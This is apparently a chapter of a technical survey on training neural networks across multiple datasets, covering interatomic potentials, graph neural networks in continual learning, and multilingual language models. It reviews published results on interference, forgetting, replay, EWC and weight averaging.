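PFP, a commercial interatomic potential from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, has used dataset labels since 2022. It adds the label, called a calculation mode, to the features of each atom. In *Matlantis-PFP v8*, Shinagawa, Takamoto and colleagues (2026) trained the latest version on 3 million r²SCAN structures, 60 million PBE structures and two other datasets.

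In r²SCAN mode, the network's formation energies for crystals had an average error of 0.080 eV per atom against experiments, the same as r²SCAN calculations themselves. In plain PBE mode, the error was 0.162 eV per atom. On this test, the network therefore matched the accuracy of the better method with an r²SCAN dataset one-twentieth the size of the PBE one. Shinagawa and colleagues don't report a network trained on the r²SCAN data alone, so it is unclear how much the PBE data contributed.

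One case of transfer between modes was reported for the first version of PFP. Its molecular dataset contained no metals such as lithium or sodium, but the network still gave physically reasonable results for structures with these metals in the molecular mode, because it had learned about them from another dataset.

### Citation, social and molecular graphs

Atomic datasets have a great advantage for joint training because the same physics underlies all of them. A citation graph and a molecule share no such underlying laws, but researchers still train "graph foundation models" on many kinds of graph, hoping that some knowledge of structure will transfer.

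Yu and colleagues compared eight of these models on 33 datasets covering seven topics, including citations, shopping, finance and molecules. The models first trained on a mixture of unlabelled graphs, then adapted to a target dataset using one or five labelled examples of each class.

When the mixture included the target graph, the models usually beat ordinary GNNs trained only on the few labelled examples. But GraphPrompt, a method that pre-trains on the target graph alone, beat all eight models on Cora and on Elliptic, a graph of financial transactions. It also had the highest macro-F1 on HIV, a set of molecules. The table gives macro-F1 with one labelled example per class.

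| Training | FB15K-237 (general facts) | HIV (molecules) | PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, labelled examples only | 13.35 | 31.22 | 52.33 |
| GraphPrompt, target dataset only | 1.42 | 36.15 | 54.32 |
| Best of the eight multi-domain models | 14.23 | 35.30 | 55.26 |

The last row favors the multi-domain models because it uses the best result among them on each test. Even so, the gaps on HIV and PROTEINS are small. The comparison also can't isolate interference, because GraphPrompt is a different method from the other eight. Isolating it would require pre-training the same model once on the target graph and once on the mixture.

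Yu and colleagues ran a controlled test of a related question by pre-training the same models on three citation graphs instead of the full mixture. They conclude that a wider range of topics generally helps, because the mixture did better in at least half of the comparisons for five of the seven target topics. This is weak evidence, since the mixture would be expected to do better in about half of the comparisons even if the range of topics made no difference. For molecules, citation graphs alone often worked better, even though the full mixture included molecules.

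| Model and target (macro-F1) | Full mixture | Citation graphs only |
|---|---|---|
| MDGPT, PCBA | 34.57 | 37.11 |
| MDGPT, BZR | 47.26 | 49.79 |
| SAMGPT, PCBA | 34.63 | 35.91 |
| SAMGPT, BZR | 48.07 | 50.81 |

### Do more graphs help?

Tong, Shan and colleagues reported in *More Domains, No Gains?* (October 2026) that existing methods gained little on Cora from additional source graphs. They give two reasons. The first is that message passing makes neighbouring nodes increasingly alike, which hides relations that the nodes' own features would reveal. The second is interference. The training loss of two existing methods swung sharply as training moved from one source graph to the next.

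Their method, FLO, trains a GNN alongside a second network that sees only the node features and no links. Each network learns to reproduce the other's judgement of which nodes are similar. To keep these targets steady, FLO takes them from a slow copy of each network, which it updates after every step:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\mu\,\bar\theta+(1-\mu)\,\theta .$$

Here $\theta$ is the current set of weights, $\bar\theta$ is the slow copy, and $\mu$ is slightly below 1. FLO visits the $S$ source graphs in turn and takes one step on each. Tong and colleagues model each step as a movement common to all the graphs plus one specific to the current graph, with the specific movements cancelling over a full cycle. The weights then swing back and forth with period $S$, and the slow copy reduces the swing to at most a fraction

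$$\rho=\frac{1-\mu}{\sqrt{(1-\mu)^2+4\mu\sin^2(\pi/S)}} .$$

With five graphs and $\mu=0.99$, the slow copy retains less than 1% of the swing, but it lags 99 steps behind the common movement. The slow copy steadies only the targets, and the GNN still takes each step on a single graph. In the same simplified model, taking every step on all the graphs together would cancel the swing, but each step would need $S$ times the computation.

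FLO had the best average results in Tong and colleagues' tests on 12 datasets, and its accuracy on Cora rose steadily as they added source graphs. Their evidence that other methods fail to benefit from more graphs comes only from Cora. Yu and colleagues found that pre-training on the target graph alone beat every multi-domain model on Cora, among other graphs, so accuracy on Cora may be unusually hard to improve with outside data.

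## Graph neural networks trained on one dataset after another

When a graph neural network (GNN) is trained on one dataset after another, changes to its weights cause forgetting, as in any other network. Forgetting has a second cause when the datasets are parts of one growing graph, such as a citation network that gains new papers. A GNN's prediction for a node depends on the node's neighbours, so new nodes and links can change the predictions for old nodes even if the weights stay fixed.

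### New links change old inputs

In the earlier chain of three papers, A is linked to B, B is linked to C, and their values are 6, 0 and 0. One layer of averaging gives A a value of 3. If the network assigns every paper above 2.5 to one class, and that class is correct for A, it classifies A correctly. When a new paper, D, with a value of −3, cites A, the average for A falls to (6 + 0 − 3)/3 = 1, and the network misclassifies A. With two layers, the change also reaches B, whose value falls from 1.67 to 1 even though D has no link to it.

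Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and other weight penalties can't prevent errors caused by new links in the graph, because these errors occur even when the weights stay the same. Comparing the scores of the old weights on the old and grown graphs shows the effect of the new links, and comparing the scores of the old and new weights on the grown graph shows the effect of the weight changes.

An overall accuracy can hide both effects. *Condensation-Concatenation Framework for Dynamic Graph Continual Learning* (2025) therefore counts individual nodes. If $C_i$ is the set of nodes that the network classifies correctly after stage $i$, and $E_{i+1}$ the set that it gets wrong after the next stage, then forgetting is

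$$\text{FM}=\frac{|C_i\cap E_{i+1}|}{|C_i|}.$$

Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 old nodes correctly. After further training, it gets 12 of those 80 wrong but gets 12 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy on the old nodes is still 80%, but this measure is 15% (12/80).

### Why a stored node is not enough

Replay is also affected by this dependence on neighbours. If the buffer holds paper A without its links, averaging gives A a value of 6 instead of 3, and the network trains on an input that never occurs in the graph. Reproducing the original input for a two-layer network requires every node within two links of A.

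That can be many nodes. *DRIFT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the average number of links per node for several standard graphs. For Arxiv, a citation graph, it is 13.8, so two layers draw on up to about 200 other papers. For Reddit, a graph of forum posts, it is 1,007, so two layers could reach a million posts if no neighbourhoods overlapped. The whole graph has only 228,000 posts, so storing one post properly could mean storing much of the dataset.

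Links between old and new nodes let message passing carry the old nodes' features into training on the new ones, which works as a kind of accidental replay. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove these links from their benchmark in *Can LLMs Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in Graph Continual Learning?*, because someone who had to delete the old data for privacy reasons would not have the links.

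None of this applies when each example is a complete graph, such as a molecule or a crystal. Adding new molecules doesn't change the old ones, and a stored molecule contains all the input the network uses.

### The 2021 graph-classification benchmark

In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks*, Carta, Cossu and colleagues (2021) tested the standard methods on whole graphs. They used handwritten digits and small photographs, converting each image into a graph of about 70 to 120 patches linked to their nearest neighbours. A third dataset contained networks of associated proteins from 37 groups of species. The GNN learned the image classes two at a time. For the proteins, it started with 17 classes and then learned five more at a time. It then had to tell all the classes in a dataset apart without knowing which stage an example came from.

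| Method | Digits (%) | Photographs (%) | Proteins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 19.19 | 17.11 | 14.47 |
| EWC | 18.95 | 17.10 | 14.15 |
| Learning without forgetting | 32.64 | 24.13 | 18.46 |
| Replay | 79.52 | 39.55 | 56.34 |
| Replay, network without links | 86.13 | 42.87 | 55.96 |

EWC made no difference. It also fails on ordinary images in this setting, so graphs are probably not to blame.

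The last row is more surprising because a simpler network that ignores the links between nodes did about as well as the GNN or better. GNNs normally beat such networks when all the data is available at once. Carta and colleagues suggest that telling two classes apart may be so easy that the GNN relies on the node features and never learns to use the links. Alternatively, the patterns of neighbours may differ so much between classes that layers trained on the old ones don't suit the new ones. An extra loss that encouraged the GNN to retain information about links raised its replay score on the photographs from 39.55% to 46.61%, which fits the first explanation, but it helped much less on the other two datasets.

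### Replaying single nodes

Zhou and Cao (2021), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Graph Neural Networks with Experience Replay*, applied replay to nodes within a graph. Their method, ER-GNN, stores as little as one node per class and adds the stored nodes to the training set for each later task. They compared three rules for choosing the nodes:

- **Mean of features:** take the nodes closest to the average for their class.
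- **Coverage:** take the nodes with the fewest nodes of other classes nearby.
- **Influence:** take the nodes whose removal would change the loss on other nodes the most, estimated without retraining.

With $|D|$ new training nodes and $|B|$ stored ones, the loss is

$$\beta L_{\text{new}}+(1-\beta)L_{\text{stored}},\qquad \beta=\frac{|B|}{|D|+|B|}.$$

On Cora, the second task has 40 new training nodes and two stored ones, so β, the weight on the new nodes' loss, is only 0.048. The two sets still have the same total weight, because each loss is a sum over nodes and 40 × 0.048 equals 2 × 0.952. Each stored node therefore counts as much as 20 new ones.

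The experiments used a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. On three Cora tasks of two classes each, average forgetting was 30.84% without replay. A buffer of one node per class reduced it to 29.17% when the nodes were chosen at random and to 21.14% when they were chosen by the influence rule, so at this size the choice of nodes mattered more than having a buffer. Forgetting fell further as the buffer grew and disappeared when the buffer held every old training node.

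The influence rule is flawed because its formula adds up each candidate's effect on the loss of the test nodes, so the test set affects which nodes the network trains on. The other two rules don't need the test set, and they did about as well on Cora when they used distances between the network's internal features, with 21.88% for the mean and 21.03% for coverage.

About two-thirds of the forgetting remained in each case. *Prompt-Driven Continual Graph Learning* (2025) also reports that replay methods forget catastrophically when they must keep memory to a minimum.

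### Topology-aware weight preserving

A weight penalty avoids the problem of storing neighbourhoods, but EWC judges each weight only by its effect on the loss. Liu, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Graph Neural Networks*, add a second term for weights that control how the network combines neighbours. Their method is called topology-aware weight preserving (TWP). The importance of weight $w_m$ is

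$$I_m=\lambda_l\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_m}\right|+\lambda_t\left|\frac{\partial\lVert e\rVert^2}{\partial w_m}\right| ,$$

where $L$ is the loss on the old task and $e$ lists the attention coefficients in a middle layer, meaning the weight that each node gives to each neighbour. The second term applies the idea behind memory aware synapses (MAS) to those coefficients instead of the network's output. For GNNs without attention, Liu and colleagues compute similar coefficients from the features of linked nodes and use them only to measure importance.

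Training on the next task then adds the penalty $\sum_m I_m(w_m-w_m^*)^2$ for every earlier task. TWP also penalises the total importance while the network learns each task, which pushes the network to rely on fewer weights and leaves more free for later tasks.

The main test split Corafull, a larger citation graph, into nine tasks of five classes each. The network only had to choose among the five classes of the current task.

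| Method (graph attention network) | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 51.6 | 46.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | 57.3 | 39.5 |
| MAS | 84.1 | 8.6 |
| EWC | 86.9 | 6.4 |
| TWP, importance score only | 88.6 | 3.7 |
| TWP, complete | 89.0 | 3.3 |
| Joint training | 91.9 | 0.1 |

EWC already recovered most of the loss here, because the task was known. The neighbour term reduced the remaining forgetting by almost half, but the comparison slightly favours TWP because Liu and colleagues chose two of its three settings separately for each dataset, while EWC and MAS used a penalty strength of 10,000 on every dataset. The results for one of the other GNN designs also need checking, because six of its seven forgetting figures on Corafull are identical to those of the attention network, including the standard deviations. This looks like a copying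 error.

### Harder tests

Later benchmarks suggest that many of the good results depended on easy tests. Cheng and colleagues examined a common setup in which the network is meant to tell all classes apart but is tested on each task's part of the graph separately. Nodes from the same part have similar features, so averaging those features identified the task with 100% accuracy. A small separate network for each task, without a GNN, could then classify the nodes well.

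They therefore tested on the whole graph accumulated so far. On Cora, TPP did worse than plain training, although it had achieved zero forgetting in the easier setup.

| Method | Cora, final accuracy (%) | Arxiv, final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GNN | 38.2 | 1.5 |
| EWC | 31.0 | 13.8 |
| Learning without forgetting | 30.8 | 1.6 |
| TPP | 13.7 | 3.4 |
| RoBERTa with class averages | 58.3 | 36.5 |
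| SimGCL | 80.0 | 33.8 |

The last two rows use pretrained language models that read the text attached to each node. One uses RoBERTa, which is fairly small. SimGCL uses a larger model, gives it a description in words of each node and its neighbours, and fine-tunes it with a low-rank adapter on the first group of classes only. Both methods then store the average features of each class and assign a new node to the class with the most similar average. Adding a class adds another average and changes no weights, so the old averages remain valid. The table doesn't separate the benefit of this approach from the benefit of pretraining, but pretraining alone was clearly not enough, since ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa through all the stages ended at 29.6% on Cora and 1.4% on Arxiv.

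Sun and colleagues also removed the sharp boundary between tasks. In their benchmark, each batch mixes nodes from several tasks, and the proportions change gradually. At time $t$, task $k$ supplies a share proportional to $\exp(-(t-\mu_k)^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\mu_k$ is the task's midpoint in the stream and $\sigma$ sets how much the tasks overlap. EWC in its usual form computes its penalty at the end of a task, but there is no definite end when tasks change gradually.

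Seven methods were adapted to this setting, including replay, MAS and three designed for graphs. On Reddit, the best of them averaged 39.9% accuracy over the run, compared with 35.3% for plain training and 98.0% for joint training. The comparison is a little unfair because joint training had all the data from the start, but a gap of 58 points leaves little doubt that the problem is unsolved for growing graphs.

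### Fine-tuning an interatomic potential

Results are much better for atomic structures, where each example is a whole graph and the network starts with broad knowledge. In *An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied SevenNet-0, an earlier model in the same family as SevenNet-Omni. SevenNet-0 was trained on MPtrj, which consists mostly of crystal structures close to equilibrium, so it underestimates the energies and forces of strained structures, a fault called softening. In simulations of solid battery electrolytes, this makes lithium atoms move too easily.

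To correct the fault, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned SevenNet-0 on a single electrolyte, Li₆PS₅Cl. They simulated it with DFT at 600 K and 1,000 K and took 1,000 snapshots, 900 for training and 100 for validation. They compared six ways of training on these for 400 epochs. For replay, they drew a random 10% of MPtrj and alternated equal-sized batches of new and old structures. For EWC, they computed the Fisher values on the roughly three-quarters of MPtrj that SevenNet-0 already predicted accurately. They call the combination of replay and EWC "reEWC".

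| Fine-tuning method | Loss on old data | Movement of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | High | Large |
| Output layers only, the rest frozen | High | Negligible |
| One-tenth of the learning rate | High | Small |
| Replay | Lower | Large |
| EWC, $\lambda=10^6$ | 0.87 | Small |
| reEWC, $\lambda=10^5$ | 0.58, close to the original model | Small, but larger than with EWC |

The loss in the table is the sum of the typical errors in energy, force and stress. Both EWC and reEWC brought it below 0.1 on the electrolyte itself.

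Training with a low learning rate moved the weights about as far as EWC did but caused much more forgetting. As in the two-weight example, the direction of the movement mattered more than the distance. Freezing everything except the output layers gave poor results on both the old and the new data.

To check whether the Fisher values identify the important weights, Kim and colleagues also added random noise to SevenNet-0's weights and measured the loss on the old data. When they spread the noise evenly, accuracy began to collapse at a noise level of about 0.01. When they scaled the same total amount of noise by the inverse of the Fisher values, so that most of it fell on supposedly unimportant weights, accuracy held up to about 0.1. This broadly agrees with Kirkpatrick and colleagues' noise test on their Atari network.

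Kim and colleagues chose λ and measured forgetting on the same sample of MPtrj, which could bias the old-data figures. They found that other values of λ changed the results only slightly, so the bias is probably small.

### Related and unrelated materials

The next test used 126 materials with the same type of crystal structure as Li₆PS₅Cl but different elements, and nine other lithium electrolytes, including oxides, nitrides, halides and a hydride. For each material, Kim and colleagues ran a DFT simulation from 300 K to 1,200 K and compared the predicted energies and forces with the DFT values on 500 snapshots.

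Plain fine-tuning raised the errors on both groups above those of the original SevenNet-0. Replay, EWC and reEWC all reduced them, even though the new training data contained only one material. Among the 126 related materials, the improvement was greatest for those rich in phosphorus, since they share the PS₄ units of Li₆PS₅Cl. Errors also fell somewhat for materials without phosphorus.

Among the nine other materials, most of the gain came from two sulphides that also contain PS₄ units. Errors for the other seven stayed about the same or rose slightly. The protected methods therefore mostly prevented damage on materials chemically unlike the training example, and these errors show little sign that the network learned anything about those materials.

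### Why EWC shifted the energies

EWC alone increased the energy errors for the oxides and nitrides, but the force errors stayed low. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a nearly constant shift in the energies of individual atoms. SevenNet-0 predicts the total energy as a sum over atoms, but DFT supplies only the total, and many ways of dividing it among the atoms fit equally well.

When the new data contains only one material, it constrains the division of energy among the atoms especially poorly. If fine-tuning raises the energy of every lithium atom by 5 meV and lowers that of every sulphur atom by 6 meV, the changes cancel in Li₆PS₅Cl, which has six lithium atoms for every five sulphur atoms. Training on Li₆PS₅Cl alone would therefore not correct them. In Li₃N, which has no sulphur, the total rises by 15 meV per formula unit. The forces don't change in either material, because they depend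 on how the energy varies as atoms move, and these shifts are the same wherever the atoms are.

EWC discourages such shifts but has no data that would reveal them. Replay reveals them by including the old crystals, which contain the same elements in many different proportions, so no single shift can cancel out in all of them.

### Why replay produced false bonds

Replay had the opposite weakness. In a simulation of Li₃N at 1,200 K using the model fine-tuned with replay, lithium atoms came within about 1 Å of each other and formed bonds that don't exist in the DFT simulation. Plain fine-tuning caused the same error and also made the nitrogen atoms move through the crystal. Kim and colleagues recalculated the simulated structures with DFT and confirmed that both models predicted energies that were too low for structures with these short bonds.

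They blame the large movement of the weights under replay. Replay corrects the network only on the kinds of structure in the replayed batch, and MPtrj consists mainly of crystals near equilibrium, where lithium atoms rarely come so close together. The network could therefore keep a low loss on both datasets while its predictions for such structures drifted. A simulation quickly reaches structures with these errors, because atoms move towards arrangements that the network wrongly predicts to be low in energy. EWC's penalty also limits the drift on structures that no dataset contains.

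### What the combination gained

In reEWC, replay keeps the atomic energies from shifting, and the EWC penalty limits drift where there is no data. With replay, λ could also be ten times smaller than with EWC alone, so the weights could move further, and the final loss on the old data was still lower.

The combination was also less sensitive to the choice of old data. When Kim and colleagues replayed only compounds that contain lithium, forgetting increased noticeably with replay alone but hardly changed with reEWC. This is useful when only an unrepresentative part of the old dataset is available.

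Kim and colleagues confirmed the ranking with simulations of how fast lithium moved in 45 of the related materials and all nine others at 800 to 1,200 K. For the related materials, every method improved on SevenNet-0, including plain fine-tuning. For the nine others, plain fine-tuning was worse than SevenNet-0, replay was about equal to it, EWC was better and reEWC was best. Static errors would not have predicted this order, since replay was more accurate than EWC on energies but less accurate on motion.

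A second simulation test checked whether the rest of the crystal held together at high temperature. In the related materials, SevenNet-0 predicted collapse too often. After plain fine-tuning, the model predicted it too rarely, presumably because Li₆PS₅Cl itself stays intact. The model trained with replay still predicted collapse too often, while the models trained with EWC and reEWC came close to DFT.

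EWC took about as long to train as plain fine-tuning, while replay and reEWC took about twice as long. None of the methods can compensate for badly chosen new data. Fine-tuning on Li₆PS₅I at 600 K, where lithium moves much less, made the models too stiff, and they underestimated how fast lithium moves in other materials.

Combining replay with diagonal EWC doesn't always help, as Wang and colleagues found with diffusion models. It helped SevenNet-0, probably because the model needed only a modest correction, so good weights for the new data lay close to the old ones.

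### Alternating batches for phonons

Two other recent studies protect a pretrained potential by continuing to train on old data, without any penalty term. In *PFT*, Koker, Gangan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model called Nequix on phonons, the vibrations of a crystal. Phonons depend on the curvature of the energy, which ordinary training on energies and forces constrains only indirectly. The method compares the model's matrix of second derivatives with the one from DFT, one randomly chosen column at a time, because the full matrix is too large for big structures.

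After each step on the phonon data, the model takes four ordinary steps on batches from MPtrj, its original training set. The table gives average errors, except for the stability score, which is an F1 score for recognising stable crystals (higher is better).

| Test | Original | Phonons only | Phonons and old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest vibration frequency (K) | 24 | 10 | 12 |
| Vibrational entropy (J/K/mol) | 32 | 11 | 14 |
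| Formation energy (eV/atom) | 0.044 | 0.247 | 0.044 |
| Stability score | 0.751 | 0.301 | 0.748 |

The old batches prevented almost all of the damage but slightly reduced phonon accuracy. Training took 35 hours on one A100 processor instead of 15, still well below the 100 hours of the original training.

Some of the damage in the middle column may come from conflicting labels rather than forgetting in the usual sense. Koker and colleagues note that the two datasets give different energies for the same materials, and nearly all the phonon materials also occur in MPtrj. A model that learns the phonon dataset's energies will therefore score badly on MPtrj's energies even if it has lost nothing else. Continued training on MPtrj also keeps the model closer to the MPtrj energies where the two datasets conflict, since four out of every five training steps use MPtrj.

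### Forgetting control for surfaces

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Bulk-oriented Universal Interatomic Potentials for Surfaces*, fine-tuned a MACE model on gold surfaces. The model had been trained on the interiors of crystals and, like SevenNet-0, was too soft. They compared plain fine-tuning on 2,000 gold structures with multi-head fine-tuning, which gives the old and new datasets separate output layers and trains on both together. The old data was 200,000 structures chosen at random from MPtrj, with a loss weight of 0.1.

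| Test error | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Multi-head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old crystals, energy (meV/atom) | 11 | 302 | 27 |
| Old crystals, force (meV/Å) | 73 | 216 | 111 |
| Gold surfaces, energy (meV/atom) | 12 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Gold surfaces, force (meV/Å) | 55 | 21 | 28 |
| Silver, copper, platinum and iridium surfaces (meV/Å²) | 27 | 88 | 16 |

The last row is the most useful for deciding whether to include old data. After plain fine-tuning on gold surfaces, the model did three times worse on these four metals than the original model, even though they are close relatives of gold. With the old data included, it did better than the original, so what it learned from gold transferred to these metals only when the old data was kept in training.

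Multi-head fine-tuning still more than doubled the energy error on the old crystals, whereas the phonon study found no measurable increase in its formation-energy error. The low weight on the old loss may well be the reason. Hwang and colleagues say that a larger weight would favour the old data, but they did not search for the best value.

Their method took about 100 times as long as plain fine-tuning, because every epoch included a full pass through the old sample. Kim and colleagues' replay only doubled the time, because they defined an epoch as one pass through the new data and drew an equal number of old structures in each epoch. Over 400 epochs, they still went through their replay set more than twice.

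### Freezing the right weights

The poor result for frozen layers in the SevenNet-0 study doesn't rule out freezing in general. In *Graph atomic cluster expansion for foundational machine learning interatomic potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2025) fine-tuned a potential called GRACE on hydrogen combustion. They froze everything except certain coefficients specific to the element of each neighbourhood's central atom. Since the new data contained only hydrogen and oxygen, the coefficients for all other elements did not change.

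| Force error (meV/Å) | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Final coefficients only | Coefficients in both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen combustion | 740.5 | 37 | 55 | 47 |
| Old data, hydrogen and oxygen atoms | 49 | 339,000 | 144 | 174 |
| Old data, other elements | 25 | 6,500 | 31 | 35 |

For a structure without hydrogen or oxygen, the frozen versions give exactly the same predictions as the original model. The small increase in the last row comes from atoms that have hydrogen or oxygen nearby. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, let the output layers of SevenNet-0 change, and the weights in those layers affect every element.

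The errors for hydrogen and oxygen roughly tripled even with most weights frozen. Some of that increase is probably unavoidable, because the combustion data comes from a different version of DFT, and Lysogorskiy and colleagues gave the network no dataset label that would let it reproduce the results of both versions.

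## Language models trained on mixed languages and tasks

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its training text mixes datasets in many languages, programming languages and subjects. Developers usually train on all of it jointly and set the sampling shares with the temperature formula or something similar, so the risk is interference, which raises the loss on each part of the mixture.

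### The curse of multilinguality

The best-studied case is the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model of fixed size gets worse at each language as developers add more languages. The effect is easy to mismeasure because, if the total amount of text stays the same, each new language leaves less text for the others, and a model trained on less French will be worse at French even without interference.

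*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports that when models were trained to turn informal spellings into standard ones, performance fell by about 40% as the number of languages grew to twelve. With the total amount of text capped, it fell by 52%. The paper acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of interference from the effects of limited capacity or reduced exposure to each language.

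*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested models that read text as images, keeping the data and computation for each language fixed. Adding languages still lowered scores on the four original languages on all five benchmarks, but a larger model trained on all the languages beat the smaller four-language model on all five.

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. It covers 774 training experiments on web text, with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights tested on 48 languages.

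### Which languages help each other

To measure how a source language affects a target language, Longpre and colleagues train one model on the target alone and another on equal amounts of both. They then count the tokens that the bilingual model needs to match the first model's loss on the target. If the first model trained on $d_{\text{mono}}$ tokens and the second needs $d_{\text{bi}}$, the transfer score is

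$$2-\frac{d_{\text{bi}}}{d_{\text{mono}}} .$$

The models had 2 billion weights, and $d_{\text{mono}}$ was 42 billion tokens. A bilingual model that needs 84 billion tokens scores 0, because it still needs 42 billion tokens of the target language, so the source language has neither helped nor hurt. One that needs only 63 billion scores 0.5, and one that needs 100 billion scores about −0.4.

Most of the 1,444 transfer scores in the published 38 × 38 language matrix are estimates. Longpre and colleagues measured 90 scores by training 45 bilingual models, one for each pair among ten languages. To estimate the rest, they took a model trained on 420 languages, trained it further on one language at a time, and recorded how its loss on the others changed. They then converted these changes into transfer scores using a statistical model fitted to the 90 measured scores. The statistical model explained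 85% of the variance in cross-validation, but all ten languages have a fair amount of text, so the scores for languages with little text are extrapolations.

Related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian, tend to help each other. English is among the five best sources for 19 of the 30 languages in the main matrix, and French for 16. Urdu and Pashto have clearly negative scores with every other language.

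The average score is −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. The typical bilingual model therefore needs about 12% more text in the target language than a monolingual one if the scripts match, and 20% more if they differ. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a shared script helps because it lets the languages share tokens. The pixel models are consistent with this explanation, since they have no tokens to share and adding languages in a familiar script hurt the original languages about as much as adding new scripts did.

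How much one language helps another barely predicts how much the second helps the first (the correlation across all pairs is −0.11). French and Spanish affect each other about equally, but Chinese and Farsi do not.

### What extra languages cost

A second set of experiments trained models of 11 sizes on mixtures of up to 50 languages, with equal amounts of each. Longpre and colleagues fitted the loss on a language with

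$$L=L_\infty+A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}}+B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}} ,$$

where $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in that language. $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The second term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

The fit gave $\phi=0.11$ and $\psi=-0.04$. If the number of languages $K$ quadruples while model size and the amount of text per language stay the same, the capacity term grows by 16% ($4^{0.11}=1.16$) and the data term shrinks by 5%. Adding languages therefore hurts a small model trained on plenty of text, but can help a large model trained on little text.

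Keeping the loss constant as cheaply as possible when the number of languages grows by a factor $r$ requires

$$\frac{N'}{N}=r^{\phi/\alpha},\qquad \frac{D'_{\text{tot}}}{D_{\text{tot}}}=r^{1+\psi/\beta},$$

where $D_{\text{tot}}$ counts the tokens in all languages. The two exponents come to about 0.24 and 0.73. Take a model with 2 billion weights, trained on ten languages with 100 billion tokens each, and suppose that its size suits that much data.

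| | 10 languages | 40 languages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (billions) | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Tokens per language (billions) | 100 | 68.5 | 0.685 |
| Total tokens (billions) | 1,000 | 2,740 | 2.74 |
| Training computation | 1 | 3.84 | 3.84 |

Each language needs 32% less text than before, because the model learns partly from the other languages. Training four separate ten-language models would take 4 times the original computation, slightly more than training the single large model. However, the large model takes more computation each time it is used, because it is 40% larger.

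By this estimate, the curse is mild and extra capacity removes it, much as it removed most of the interference in the UMA models of atomic structures. But the law describes an average language and doesn't account for repetition. Many languages have fewer than 68.5 billion tokens of text, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text.

It is unclear which part of a model runs out of capacity. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) lists three candidates: the internal features, the attention heads that pass information between words, and the vocabulary of tokens. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the feature space needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages, so its size may not be a hard limit. Trained models still get worse as languages are added,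 by an amount that depends on the data, computation and test.

### Splitting instruction data by conflict

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers and often combines more than a hundred datasets. Gradient surgery is impractical at this scale. PCGrad would have to store 816 GB of gradients, at 16 bits per number, to train a model with 3 billion weights on 136 datasets.

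Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, use the gradients only once, before training. Their method, MERIT, has five steps:

1. At the starting model, average the gradient over up to 200 examples from each dataset, and compute the gradient cosine for every pair of datasets.
2. Apply principal component analysis to the table of cosines. This finds the few axes along which the datasets disagree most.
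3. Split the datasets in two along the first axis, with equal numbers of examples on each side. Split each half along the second axis, and so on. One, two or three axes give two, four or eight groups.
4. Fine-tune a separate copy of the starting model on each group.
5. Average the weights of the copies, in proportion to the number of tokens each trained on.

Each example is still used as often as in joint training, but datasets that would change the weights in conflicting ways mostly train different copies of the model. The copies don't need to communicate during training, so they can run on separate machines.

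### When averaging weights works

The two-weight example shows why averaging the weights of two networks can work. Suppose one copy trains on A and another on B, both starting from (0, 0).

| Training | End point | $L_A$ | $L_B$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B only | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.36 | 0 | 1.36 |
| Average of the two | (1.25, 0.75) | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Joint training | (1.02, 1.80) | 0.164 | 0.016 | 0.18 |

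The average beats both copies on the sum of the losses. For a quadratic loss with no negative curvature, the average is never worse than the copies' mean loss, and it is better by

$$\tfrac12\sum_\ell \lambda_\ell\,\mathrm{Var}_k\!\left(u_\ell^{\top}\theta_k\right),$$

where $\theta_k$ are the weights of copy $k$, $u_\ell$ are the directions of curvature and $\lambda_\ell$ is the curvature in each. Averaging gains most when the copies disagree along sharply curved directions, because their errors there cancel. Choi and Kim argue that gradient conflicts tend to lie along such directions. Their measurements support this only in part: in the 3-billion-weight model, the closest match between the two sets of directions was an angle of 69.5°, where 90° would mean no relation.

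The formula applies only if all the copies stay in one bowl-shaped region of the loss, which is likely when they start from the same well-trained model. One can test this by recording the loss along a straight line from one copy's weights to another's. If the loss rises above a straight line drawn between its values at the two ends, there is a ridge between the copies. Choi and Kim found no ridge on any of the ten paths they tested.

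The copies also have to train long enough. In a test with plain gradient descent and a very low learning rate, the eight-group version scored 17.3, against 51.3 for the two-group version and 51.7 for two epochs of joint training. Choi and Kim explain that the copies had barely diverged, so averaging them could not help much. Each of the eight copies also took only about an eighth of the steps.

Even under ideal conditions, the formula does not imply that averaging will beat joint training, and in the two-weight example averaging does much worse. In practice, too, a four-group average had a training loss of 1.17 on the full mixture after one epoch, against 0.56 for the jointly trained model. If averaging gives better test scores, it must either generalise better or preserve more of what the starting model could do. Choi and Kim favour the first explanation, and point out that the averaged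 weights had moved only 38% as far from the starting model as the jointly trained ones.

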